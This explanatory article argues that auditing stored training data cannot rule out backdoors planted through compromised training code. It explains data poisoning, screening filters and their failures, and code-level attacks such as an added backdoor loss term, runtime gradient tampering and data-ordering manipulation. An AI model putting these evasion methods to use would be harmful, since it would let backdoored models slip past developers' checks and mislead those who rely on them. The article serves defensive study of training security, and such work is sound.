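# Why dataset auditing cannot detect training-pipeline compromise

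## What turns a dataset into a model, and where can an attacker intervene?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training run, rather than a programmer, sets these weights. For each example in a collection, it compares the model's output with the answer given in the example, then adjusts the weights so that the next output is a little closer. The collection is called the training dataset, and each example in it is a record, such as a labelled photograph or a page of text.

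Because the records shape the model so directly, people deciding whether to rely on a model often start with a dataset audit, in which they check where the records came from, whether the labels are right and whether anyone has tampered with them. The training pipeline turns those records into a model. It includes everything between the stored data and the finished weights: the code that loads and prepares the records, the code that scores the model's answers, the underlying libraries, the random numbers and the hardware. A training-pipeline compromise is an unauthorized change to the code or its environment, made to alter what the model learns. How much an auditor could learn about such a change from the records depends on what happens to a record after it leaves the disk.

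### From a stored record to a change in the weights

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a public collection of 1,281,167 images under 1,000 labels, using settings typical of the field.

The cat picture is stored as a compressed image file with a label. A loader, the code that shuffles and reads the records, decodes the file into a grid of numbers and looks up the label. Preprocessing code then resizes the grid and rescales its values. Most recipes for images also use augmentation, which crops each picture at random and flips some of them left to right, so that the model learns about cats and not about particular photographs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's run passed over the dataset 90 times. With random cropping, a run of that length would train the model on about 90 versions of the cat picture, and hardly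 any would have exactly the same pixel values as the stored image.

The loader groups the prepared picture with 255 others into a batch, and for each picture the model outputs a probability for each of the 1,000 labels. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that guesses evenly among 1,000 labels gives "cat" a probability of 0.001 and has a loss of about 6.9. The loss falls to about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and reaches zero at a probability of 1.

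Next comes the gradient. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The training code works it out by going backwards through the model from the loss, and the optimiser then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{(\tilde{x},\,y)\in B_t} L(\theta_t(\tilde{x}),\,y)$$

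Here θ is the model's weights, θ(x̃) is its output on the prepared input x̃, y is the label, L is the loss function and B is the batch at step t. The learning rate η sets the step size. This is stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser; others, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients. With batches of 256, one pass over ImageNet takes about 5,000 updates and the whole run takes about 450,000. The cat image is used in 90 of those updates and contributes 1/256 of the gradient each time.

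This formula uses x̃, the grid that the loader and preprocessing code produced; y, the label as it stood in memory at that moment; and L, whatever the loss code computes. The stored file does not appear in it. In an uncompromised pipeline, all three follow from the stored record as the developer intended, but nothing in the arithmetic ensures this.

The training code periodically saves the weights to disk as a checkpoint, and the last checkpoint is usually the model people use. A dataset alone is not enough to recreate a checkpoint. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) restarted the training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point. This was possible because Pythia's developers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the optimiser.

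Language models are trained in the same loop. The record is a document, the loader cuts it into short pieces called tokens, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted each next token. Developers also train in several stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) uses four: pretraining on a large body of text, fine-tuning on worked examples, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's own attempts and rewards the good ones. Each stage has its own records and loss code. In reinforcement learning, much of the training data is text the model has just produced and scores a program has just computed, neither of which exists in a stored dataset before the run begins.

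### Backdoors and triggers

Attackers in this literature usually try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example for images, in which a model for self-driving cars recognises traffic signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed-limit sign. For text, Souly and colleagues trained language models that wrote normally until a certain string of characters appeared in the prompt, and then produced gibberish.

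A backdoored model θ* gives the right answer, θ*(x) = y, on every ordinary input x, and the attacker's answer, θ*(x*) = y*, on every input x* that contains the trigger. The attacker does not always have to insert the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a film director's name as one trigger, and any reviewer might write it without knowing its effect.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan et al., 2020) defines both accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Testing on held-out records measures only accuracy on clean inputs, since those records will rarely contain the trigger, and a good attack barely changes that accuracy.

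A backdoor is a property of the finished model. One way to produce it is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training records so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. There may be other ways, because anything that changes x̃, y, L or θ in the update rule during the run can change what the model learns. Writers often confuse backdoors with data poisoning because so many published backdoors began as poisoned records.

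### Who can touch what

Reviews tend to rank attackers by how much access they have. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, ranks them from those who fully control the model, the training process and the data to those who can only insert some bad samples into part of the dataset. For judging a dataset audit, where attackers have access matters more than how much they have.

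A record-level attacker alters only records. They might edit web pages that a developer will later collect, or work for a contractor that supplies training examples. They can see their own contributions and whatever else is public, but they don't control the rest of the pipeline. Altering records can still be enough to plant a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted the gibberish backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although 100 documents did not. For the largest model, the poisoned text was 0.00016% of the training tokens. Later training on good data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, backdoors from poisoned pretraining text survived clean data in all the later stages. But the poisoned documents are all in the stored dataset, where somebody could in principle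 find them.

An attacker who compromises the training code doesn't need to see the dataset. Much of the code in a typical pipeline comes from open-source projects and outside vendors, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider an attacker who compromises the part that computes the loss, which other people then use to train their models. They call the attack blind because the attacker cannot see the actual records, the training run or the resulting model, and knows only the task, the likely model designs and the general kind of data.

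Malicious training code has much more access than the person who wrote it, because it can read the current batch, the labels and the model while it runs. What it can change depends on where it is in the pipeline. Code in the loss computation can calculate gradients but cannot apply them to the weights itself, so it can affect training only through the loss value it returns. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious module in the runtime, the software that carries out the model's arithmetic on the hardware. This module can read the augmented inputs, labels, gradients and weights. In the framework that gives it the most access, it can also overwrite gradients and weights just before the optimiser takes its step. It can read only the batches that pass through memory, not the whole dataset. None of this requires changing a file in storage.

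The third possibility is a job-level attacker, who runs the whole training job. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a simple case in which a customer has a clean dataset and a model design but too little computing power, hires a company to do the training, and gets back a model with a backdoor. This attacker can see and change everything, including the records, the code and the checkpoint. The attacker may even use ordinary data poisoning with standard training code. But the poisoned records are in the attacker's working copy, and the customer's own copy stays clean, so an auditor who examines the customer's copy does not see the altered data used in training. The customer also depends on the attacker for any information about the run.

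These positions can overlap. The backdoor that Rahaman and colleagues demonstrate needs a partner to plant at least one marked record, whose effect the module then magnifies during training, so the stored data are not strictly clean. Gao and colleagues count six places to attack, more than those described here. The others include ready-made models that someone else trained and a developer downloads and builds on, and model weights that an attacker tampers with after deployment.

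When attackers are ranked by the access they have, those who compromise code look weak. Gao and colleagues say that code compromise demands the least of the attacker, and add that it could reach the most victims. Li and colleagues likewise put it in their weakest category, which covers organisations that train on their own private data, on their own premises, with trusted staff. Yet a dataset audit would look most reassuring at such an organisation, because the data are private and well guarded and the audit will probably find no problems. Gao and colleagues list inspecting stored data as a possible countermeasure for only one of their six attack surfaces, the collection of data from untrusted sources.

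### Audit, assurance and the trusted base

People use "audit" to mean both an examination and the confidence they take from it, but the two are different. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. It defines assurance as the grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. Assurance therefore always concerns a particular claim, and an audit can provide it only for claims that its evidence covers, however well the auditor does the work.

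Drawing a conclusion from evidence usually requires assumptions about things nobody examined. Computer security has a related term, the *trusted computing base (TCB)*, which NIST defines as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. If part of that base is corrupt, the policy may fail even if everything outside it works correctly. By analogy, the trusted base of an audit is everything that must be uncompromised for the audit's conclusion to follow from its evidence. "Trusted" means only that the conclusion depends on it, whether or not anyone has checked that it deserves trust.

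Suppose an auditor checks a dataset and finds no poisoned records. The claim that the stored records are free of poison rests on a fairly small trusted base: the auditor, the scanning tools, and the documents that describe where the files came from. Using the same findings to claim that a model trained on these records has no backdoor also requires trusting the loader, the preprocessing and loss code, the optimiser, every library underneath them, the starting weights, the machines, and whoever ran the job. Rahaman and colleagues criticise this reliance on the runtime in particular, which they say is trusted by default, while dataset audits examine the inputs and provenance tools examine the resulting model.

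Most people want the stronger claim. NIST's *System Assurance* entry defines system assurance as justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether introduced deliberately or accidentally, at any point in its life cycle. That definition covers the training run as well as the data.

Auditors of whole AI companies face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of audit, graded partly by what they leave untested. More evidence reduces what an auditor has to take on trust but never eliminates it. At the lowest level, the auditor receives the company's written attestations about its training processes and takes them largely at face value. Two levels up, the auditor has the training data, full access to the models and detailed logs, but still assumes that the monitoring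 works as intended and could miss a compromised hardware supply chain.

A dataset audit alone leaves nearly all of the training pipeline inside that base. Suppose an audit correctly finds that every stored record is clean. What can anyone then conclude about the trained model?

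## What does a dataset audit establish?

An auditor can come close to proving that the files on disk are the files the developer collected, but can only estimate whether the labels are right. Estimating whether the files contain poison is harder, because there may be very few poisoned records and an attacker may have made them look ordinary. These findings are all about the records, so the auditor needs a further premise, usually unstated, to conclude anything about the model.

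### Provenance

Checking provenance starts with records of where each item came from. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that AI developers keep the web address and collection time of each page they gather and, for model-written text, the model's name. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation, so that an investigator who later finds poison can trace it to the step that introduced it.

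A manifest ties these notes to files by listing each file's source and cryptographic hash, a fixed-length string computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one pixel of a cat picture produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

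If an auditor recomputes a file's hash and it matches the manifest, the file is, for all practical purposes, bit for bit the one that was hashed when the manifest was written. This check takes little compute, and nobody has to read the file. But it only rules out later changes. If an attacker edited a web page a week before the developer collected it, the manifest contains the hash of the poisoned page, which will keep matching. Someone who can rewrite both a file and its manifest entry can also make the two agree. Banerjee and Aarne therefore combine periodic re-hashing with write-once storage and a rule that more than one person must approve any change to the dataset.

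The check covers only files on the list. An attacker inside the company could feed extra records into the training run, and every listed file would still match. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, therefore includes tamper-proof tracking of all training data in its preferred plan. The author suspects that frontier AI companies currently audit the finished model but don't track all their data this way or reliably prevent someone from replacing a deployed model.

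### Labels

In re-annotation, the auditor asks new annotators to label a sample of records without seeing the stored labels. In a disagreement check, the auditor trains a model on other records and looks for cases where its prediction differs from the stored label. A mismatch does not prove tampering, since careful people also disagree about blurred photographs. A cluster of mismatches is more suspicious when the stored label is always one class and the new label is always another.

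Either check should work well against the kind of poison early researchers studied. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) added an image like a sticky note to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. They also added a fixed signature to positive film reviews and labelled the reviews negative. Anyone who re-annotated these records would notice that the labels were wrong.

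Chen and colleagues ran a form of disagreement check. They removed a suspect group of records, trained a new model on the rest and used it to classify the group. The new model classified poisoned images of handwritten digits as the original digit 90% to 98% of the time. It classified the altered stop signs as stop signs only 45% of the time, but never as speed limit signs, so the group still stood out.

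Label checks don't detect poisoned records whose labels are correct, as in the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). They also don't apply to most of the text used to pretrain language models, because it has no separate labels. An auditor can still search that text for poison by looking for strange passages, but this is a different kind of check.

### Sampling for poison

The simplest way to look for poison is to read some of the records. If k of N records are poisoned and the auditor draws n at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned record is

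$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

The term in brackets is the chance that a single draw is clean, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n draws are clean. (The formula allows the same record to come up twice, which hardly matters when N is much larger than n.)

Suppose 250 of a dataset's 100 million documents are poisoned, a rate of 0.00025%. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents has a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

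By the same formula, an auditor who reads a sample of 10,000 documents and finds no poison can be 95% confident that the poison rate is below about 0.03%. In this dataset, 0.03% is 30,000 documents, or 120 times as many as the attacker used.

These figures also assume that the reader recognises every poisoned document they read. If the reader notices only half of them, the chance of success with 10,000 documents falls to about 1.2%.

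### Why 250 documents matter

Experiments by Souly and colleagues undermine researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that assumption held, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data, and a sample of fixed size would be equally likely to reveal a successful attack at any scale.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

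Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor by comparing the perplexity of the model's output (how improbable the text is) with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by over 200 by the end of training at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and little on their share of the data.

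Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

If attackers still need only a few hundred poisoned documents as datasets grow, a sample of a given size becomes less likely to find any. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, a random sample of 10,000 would include at least one about 0.25% of the time.

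There are good reasons to doubt that 250 poisoned documents would always be enough. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German, in models with up to 13 billion weights. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tracked backdoors through those stages, but at least some of its tests used a poison rate of 0.1%, far above the share that was enough to make the 13-billion-weight models write gibberish.

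For some kinds of poison, the poisoned share of the dataset does matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that gave them a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 records worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases. An attacker using this method would have to control much more of the dataset. But an auditor cannot know in advance which kind of attack to expect, and a sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly miss the demonstrated attack that used only 250.

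### Early methods for screening every record

Sampling misses rare poisoned records, so auditors can instead use software to examine every record. Two well-known methods from 2018 do this by running the records through a trained model.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, begin by training a model on the suspect dataset. They then take all the records with one label and collect each record's representation, the list of numbers that a late layer of the model produces for it. Clean pictures of birds contain many different cues that they show birds. In a picture of a plane that an attacker has marked with a trigger and labelled "bird", the trigger is the best cue, so training makes the model respond strongly to it. The poisoned pictures then tend to lie apart from the clean ones. Each record gets an outlier score:

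$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

Here R(x_i) is the representation of record i, R̂ is the average for that label, and v is the direction in which the representations vary most. The auditor removes the records with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. In one test they added 500 poisoned images to the "cat" class, and the backdoor then worked on 92% of triggered test images. The method removed all 500, and after retraining the backdoor worked on none of them. The method missed some poisoned images in other tests, including 57 of 250 in one, though the backdoor's success rate in that test still fell from 74% to 2%. Applying the same statistics to the raw pixels did not work, so the method needed the trained model.

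The mathematical guarantee behind the method is weaker when poison is rare. It requires

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of the clean and poisoned records, σ² limits how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. If 250 poisoned documents sat in a single class of 100 million, the required distance would be about 1,550σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might work with less, but the theory gives little comfort at such low rates.

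Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, also starts by training a model on the suspect data. For each label, it collects the activations of the last hidden layer, compresses them to ten numbers per record and splits the records into two groups. It does this even when the data is clean, so the auditor has to judge whether one group is suspicious. One sign of poison is a small group, because clean classes in their tests split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while poison usually formed a small group of its own. They found that retraining a model and reclassifying the records was a more reliable check than comparing group sizes.

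The clustering sorted clean from poisoned records with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, compared with 58.6% for the same clustering on raw images. It reached 100% on traffic signs and film reviews. But these poison rates were high. In the traffic-sign tests, poisoning 10% or less of the target class failed to plant a backdoor.

Both ideas soon proved less effective against subtler attacks. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, 100 of 800 images were poisoned. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images but caught none of the poisoned ones in most tests, even though the researchers had told the method which class to search. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates the groups poorly when the trigger is as small as one pixel. Such methods can also raise false alarms. *GradSentry*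 (2026) found that two clustering-based filters flagged many records in several entirely clean datasets. Researchers are still working on spectral signatures, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that process source code.

Both methods work only if the poisoned records are in the file. The auditor runs stored records through a model and looks for a group that differs from the rest. If no stored record contains the trigger, no such group exists, regardless of how the deployed model would respond to the trigger.

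### How well does current screening work?

Recent results range from excellent to useless, depending on the poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a new filter on 19 poisoned datasets, each combining data types such as images and text. The filter caught at least 90% of the poisoned records in each dataset. Three older filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average, and the best of the three also threw out 23% of the clean records. TraceGuard's worst false-positive rate was 16.2%. The filter's developers ran these tests themselves, on datasets they knew contained poison.

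Statistical filters for text often flag improbable records, on the theory that a trigger makes a sentence look odd. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tried such a filter on three poisoned datasets, allowing it to flag at most 5% of the clean records. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned records in one dataset and none in the other two, because the poisoned records were typically more predictable than the clean ones. A filter for unusually predictable text might have done better, but an auditor would have to know to use one.

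A language model can instead read every record and judge whether it seems suspicious. Draganov and colleagues found that both a language-model judge and a simple word-frequency filter caught every poisoned record in a standard backdoor dataset. On their own datasets, in which every record was poisoned, neither caught more than 6%, even with detailed knowledge of the attack. The basic versions flagged 7.8% and 3.6% of clean records, so a flag was almost no evidence that a record was poisoned. Any random sample from these datasets would have contained only poisoned records, so the sampling formula would have given a 100% chance of detection, but both methods failed to recognise most of them.

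A filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents still lets some through, so an attacker who needs 250 to survive must plant 250,000. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker working alone, but 250,000 documents may still be a small share of the data. For a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion training tokens, Banerjee and Aarne calculate that the attacker would need to poison only 0.00029% of the tokens, assuming 1,150 tokens per document. With the average of 1,680 that Souly and colleagues report, the figure is 0.00042%. Both figures also depend on 250 documents still being enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

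False positives matter too. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents in a set of 100 million and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It will flag about a million documents, of which about one in 4,000 will be poisoned. The developer can discard everything flagged, losing about a million clean documents, or pay people to read it.

### From clean records to a clean model

If a dataset passes all of these checks, the auditor can say that the listed files have not changed since the date of the manifest and that new annotators mostly agree with the labels. The auditor can also put an upper limit on the share of records that contain recognisable poison. This is useful evidence against a record-level attacker, who can reach the model only through the records.

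To conclude that the model has no backdoor from poisoning or from tampering during training, the auditor needs a longer argument:

1. The stored records contain no poison.
2. The declared procedure produced this model from these records and no others.
3. The declared procedure does not plant a backdoor when it runs on clean records.

The audit gives evidence only for the first premise. People tend to leave out the second, which combines several claims that could fail separately. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) separate some of these claims while considering a different problem. They propose a public trust that would license training data to AI companies, and they ask how it could check that a company had used only the trust's data. The trust would have to verify that the company trained on the licensed dataset, that it used no other data, and that the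 model it deployed was the one it had trained.

A hash can help with the last of these claims. If the trust has verified a set of final weights, it can give their hash to the company that hosts the model, which compares it with the hash of the weights it receives. For the other two claims, Chan and colleagues turn to tests of the trained model and records of the training run, because the dataset cannot show what a company did with it. All three claims could be true and the second premise still false, because a company could train on exactly the right records, add nothing and deploy the resulting weights while its loss code computed something other than the declared loss.

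The two screening papers from 2018 state this assumption explicitly. Tran and colleagues consider an attacker who can reach the data but "does not train the model", and Chen and colleagues consider one who "cannot manipulate the training process or final model". Their experiments show that, under those conditions, removing the poisoned records and retraining can remove the backdoor. If the attacker has changed the training code instead, the auditor may find the same files, hashes and labels as after an uncompromised run.

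## How can a model be backdoored when every stored record is clean?

Even a model with only two weights can have a backdoor that an examination of its training data could never reveal. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the model computes

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The dataset has one record, the input (1, 0) with a target output of 1. Both weights start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the matching input. With a learning rate of 0.5, training on this record moves w₁ to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1. The gradient for w₂ is always zero because x₂ is zero, so w₂ stays at 0.

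Now suppose an attacker changes the code so that every step also trains on an invented input, (1, 1), with a target of −1. Fitting both examples requires w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = −1, so training converges to w₂ = −2.

Both models output exactly 1 on the stored record, and both have zero loss on the dataset. On the input (1, 1), which contains the trigger x₂ = 1, the honest model outputs 1 and the compromised model outputs −1. The invented input existed only in memory, so the dataset file is identical in both cases.

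The stored record determines w₁ but does not constrain w₂, and neither would a million more records if x₂ were 0 in all of them. The honest model has w₂ = 0 only because training started there. An attacker who could change the starting weights could set w₂ to −2 and leave the rest of the code alone. Ordinary training on the clean record would then produce the same backdoored model.

Real photographs don't have a pixel that is always 0, so an attacker picks a trigger that rarely or never occurs in them. The trigger needs to be rare because the two tasks conflict wherever it appears in real data. If the dataset also contained (1, 1) with a correct target of 1, the model would be trained toward both 1 and the attacker's invented target of −1 for the same input. With equal weight on every example, it would learn to output 0, which is halfway between the two targets and wrong for both.

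### Adding a term to the loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied the same idea to working image and text classifiers. Their malicious loss code first works out each batch's ordinary loss on the main task. It then makes copies of the inputs in memory, adds the trigger to them, gives them the attacker's label and works out a second loss on the copies. The value it returns to the rest of the pipeline is a weighted sum:

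$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{main}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

After that, training runs as the developer wrote it. The optimiser lowers ℓ as it would any other loss, which trains the model on both tasks at once.

The attacker needs a good value for α. If it is too high, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too low, the model does its main job badly and somebody notices. A developer would try several values and compare the results, but this attacker never sees the data or the trained model. The code therefore sets α while it runs, using an existing method for training one model on several tasks. It computes the gradient of each loss separately and picks the α that makes their weighted sum as short as possible:

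$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\ \left\lVert \alpha\, g_{\text{main}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{backdoor}} \right\rVert^2$$

The two-weight model shows why this helps. At the start of training, the gradient is (−1, 0) for the stored record and (1, 1) for the invented input. With equal weights they average to (0, 0.5), so the first step changes only w₂ and does not reduce the loss on the stored record. The shortest combination, at α = 0.6, is (−0.2, 0.4). A small step against that gradient raises w₁ and lowers w₂, which reduces both losses.

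Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared setting the loss weights during training with fixing them in advance, using a model that reads handwritten two-digit numbers. They planted two backdoors, one that makes the model add the digits and one that makes it multiply them, so a triggered 73 comes out as 10 or 21. With each of the three losses fixed at a weight of 0.33, the model was 94.5% accurate on ordinary numbers, and the backdoors worked 93% and 94% of the time. With the weights set during training, accuracy was 96.0% and both backdoors worked over 95% of the time. A model with no backdoor was 95.8% accurate.

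The table gives the main results. Each pair of figures compares a model without the backdoor to one with it.

| Main task | Trigger and its effect | Main accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern: label as "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Single pixel: label as "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Toy in the scene: label as "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
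| Counting faces in a photo | Single pixel: identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | Director's name: label as positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The film-review model's main accuracy fell by only a tenth of a percentage point, partly because very few test reviews mention the director, Ed Wood. The model initially classified 53% of reviews containing his name as positive. This is not a sign of an earlier backdoor, since a model without one would presumably classify about half of them as positive.

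The invented inputs need only loosely resemble the real trigger. In the toy experiment, the code represented an Android figurine during training by drawing green and yellow rectangles onto each picture. The researchers then photographed the real figurine at a zoo to test the physical trigger.

The face-counting backdoor switches the model from counting faces to identifying people. The model normally outputs a count from one to "five or more". When the trigger is present, it uses the same five outputs to report which of four particular people is in the photograph, or that none of them is. This worked 62% of the time, much less reliably than the other backdoors, but the training data was badly unbalanced, with more than 22,000 pictures showing none of the four.

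All of these models are classifiers, and the one that classifies film reviews has only 82 million weights, so the experiments don't show how well the attack would work during the pretraining of a large language model. Pretraining has the same vulnerability, though, because code computes the loss there too.

### Why limiting each record's influence did not help

Some defences against data poisoning don't search for poisoned records. They try to stop a small number of records from having much effect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested one that shortens any gradient longer than a set bound S and then adds random noise:

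$$\tilde{g} = \text{Clip}(g, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The defence relies on poisoned records being rare. Ordinary records push the weights in broadly useful directions thousands of times, whereas the clipped gradients of a few poisoned records are unlikely to outweigh the noise.

The researchers fine-tuned the ImageNet classifier with S = 10 and σ = 0.05. These settings stopped an attacker who had poisoned 1% of the training records and kept accuracy on ordinary pictures at 66%. The loss-computation attack still succeeded on 99% of triggered pictures, with the same 66% accuracy on ordinary ones. The attack adds the backdoor term in every batch, so every gradient has a component that trains the backdoor. Clipping shortens the gradients but doesn't remove that component.

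The data poisoner altered only 1% of the records, while the code-level attacker had some influence on every update. Poisoning most of the stored records might also have beaten the defence, but an auditor could hardly miss so many. A code-level attacker doesn't have to trade the strength of the attack against the number of altered records left in the file, as a data poisoner does.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built a lighter version of the attack, mainly to save computing time. It alters half the inputs in a tenth of the batches, or 5% of all training inputs. With their 10,000 film reviews, that is about 500 altered reviews in each pass over the data, although none of the stored reviews are altered. Accuracy on ordinary reviews ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack. They expect clipping and noise to work better against this version, but a developer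 who trains on trusted, private data has little reason to switch on a defence against poisoned records.

### Changing the order of clean records

The loss-computation attack creates new inputs. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) examines what an attacker could do using only the developer's own records, correctly labelled and unaltered.

Stochastic gradient descent relies on the code drawing records at random, so that the errors of individual batches tend to cancel out. The order of the records affects the result even in a model with one weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. One record has a target of 1 and another has a target of −1, and the loss on each is half the squared distance between the weight and the target. Training once on each record leaves the weight at −0.25 if the record with target 1 comes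 first, and at 0.25 if it comes second.

For a pass over N batches, Shumailov and colleagues separate the part of the change that depends on order from the part that doesn't:

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

Here g is the gradient of a batch and H is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, both computed at the starting weights θ₁. Only the double sum depends on the order of the batches, because each batch updates weights that earlier batches have already changed. The learning rate η is usually small and η² is smaller still, so the order of a well-shuffled dataset normally matters little. The attacker looks for orders that have a larger effect, for example by sorting records from lowest loss to highest.

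In one set of tests, the researchers kept the contents of each batch and changed only the order of the batches. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, depending on the sorting rule. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 labels, it fell from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. Accuracy on a collection of news articles barely changed. Rearranging individual records among the batches did far more damage. The highest accuracy any image model reached under this attack was 31%, during the first pass, when the attacker was still only recording the data. In nearly all later passes, accuracy was close to chance.

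The milder attack depended heavily on the batches staying the same. When the training code formed new batches for every pass, as it ordinarily does, reordering them lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Rearranging individual records was still destructive.

This is sabotage, and a developer who tests the model will usually notice it. A backdoor needs a more selective method. Each update depends only on the combined gradient of the batch, and different sets of pictures can have similar combined gradients. The attacker's code computes the gradient for a batch of pictures with the trigger, which shows how training on them would change the weights. It then tries random selections of clean pictures and trains the model on the one whose gradient is closest, so the model never trains on a picture with the trigger.

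Shumailov and colleagues describe their backdoor attack as changing the order of the data. But the attack's code also chooses which records the model trains on and how often, so some can repeat and others may never appear. Their experiments don't show that order alone can plant a backdoor when the model trains on every record exactly once per pass.

Without an attack, about 10% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures got the attacker's label by chance, and adding triggered pictures to the dataset raised this to over 99%. When the model trained only on clean pictures, a flag-like pattern across the whole image worked on 91% of pictures if the attacker could compute the model's own gradients. The success rate varied between target labels, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, and fell to 69% with larger batches. An attacker who had no access to the model and had to train a stand-in alongside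 it succeeded on 49% to 68% of pictures. A trigger made of nine white lines worked on only 22% to 34% with access to the model and 16% to 18% without.

A small test on text showed a similar pattern. The trigger for a news classifier was fifty commas, and the attack worked on 69% of triggered articles with a batch size of 32 but on only 5% with a batch size of 128.

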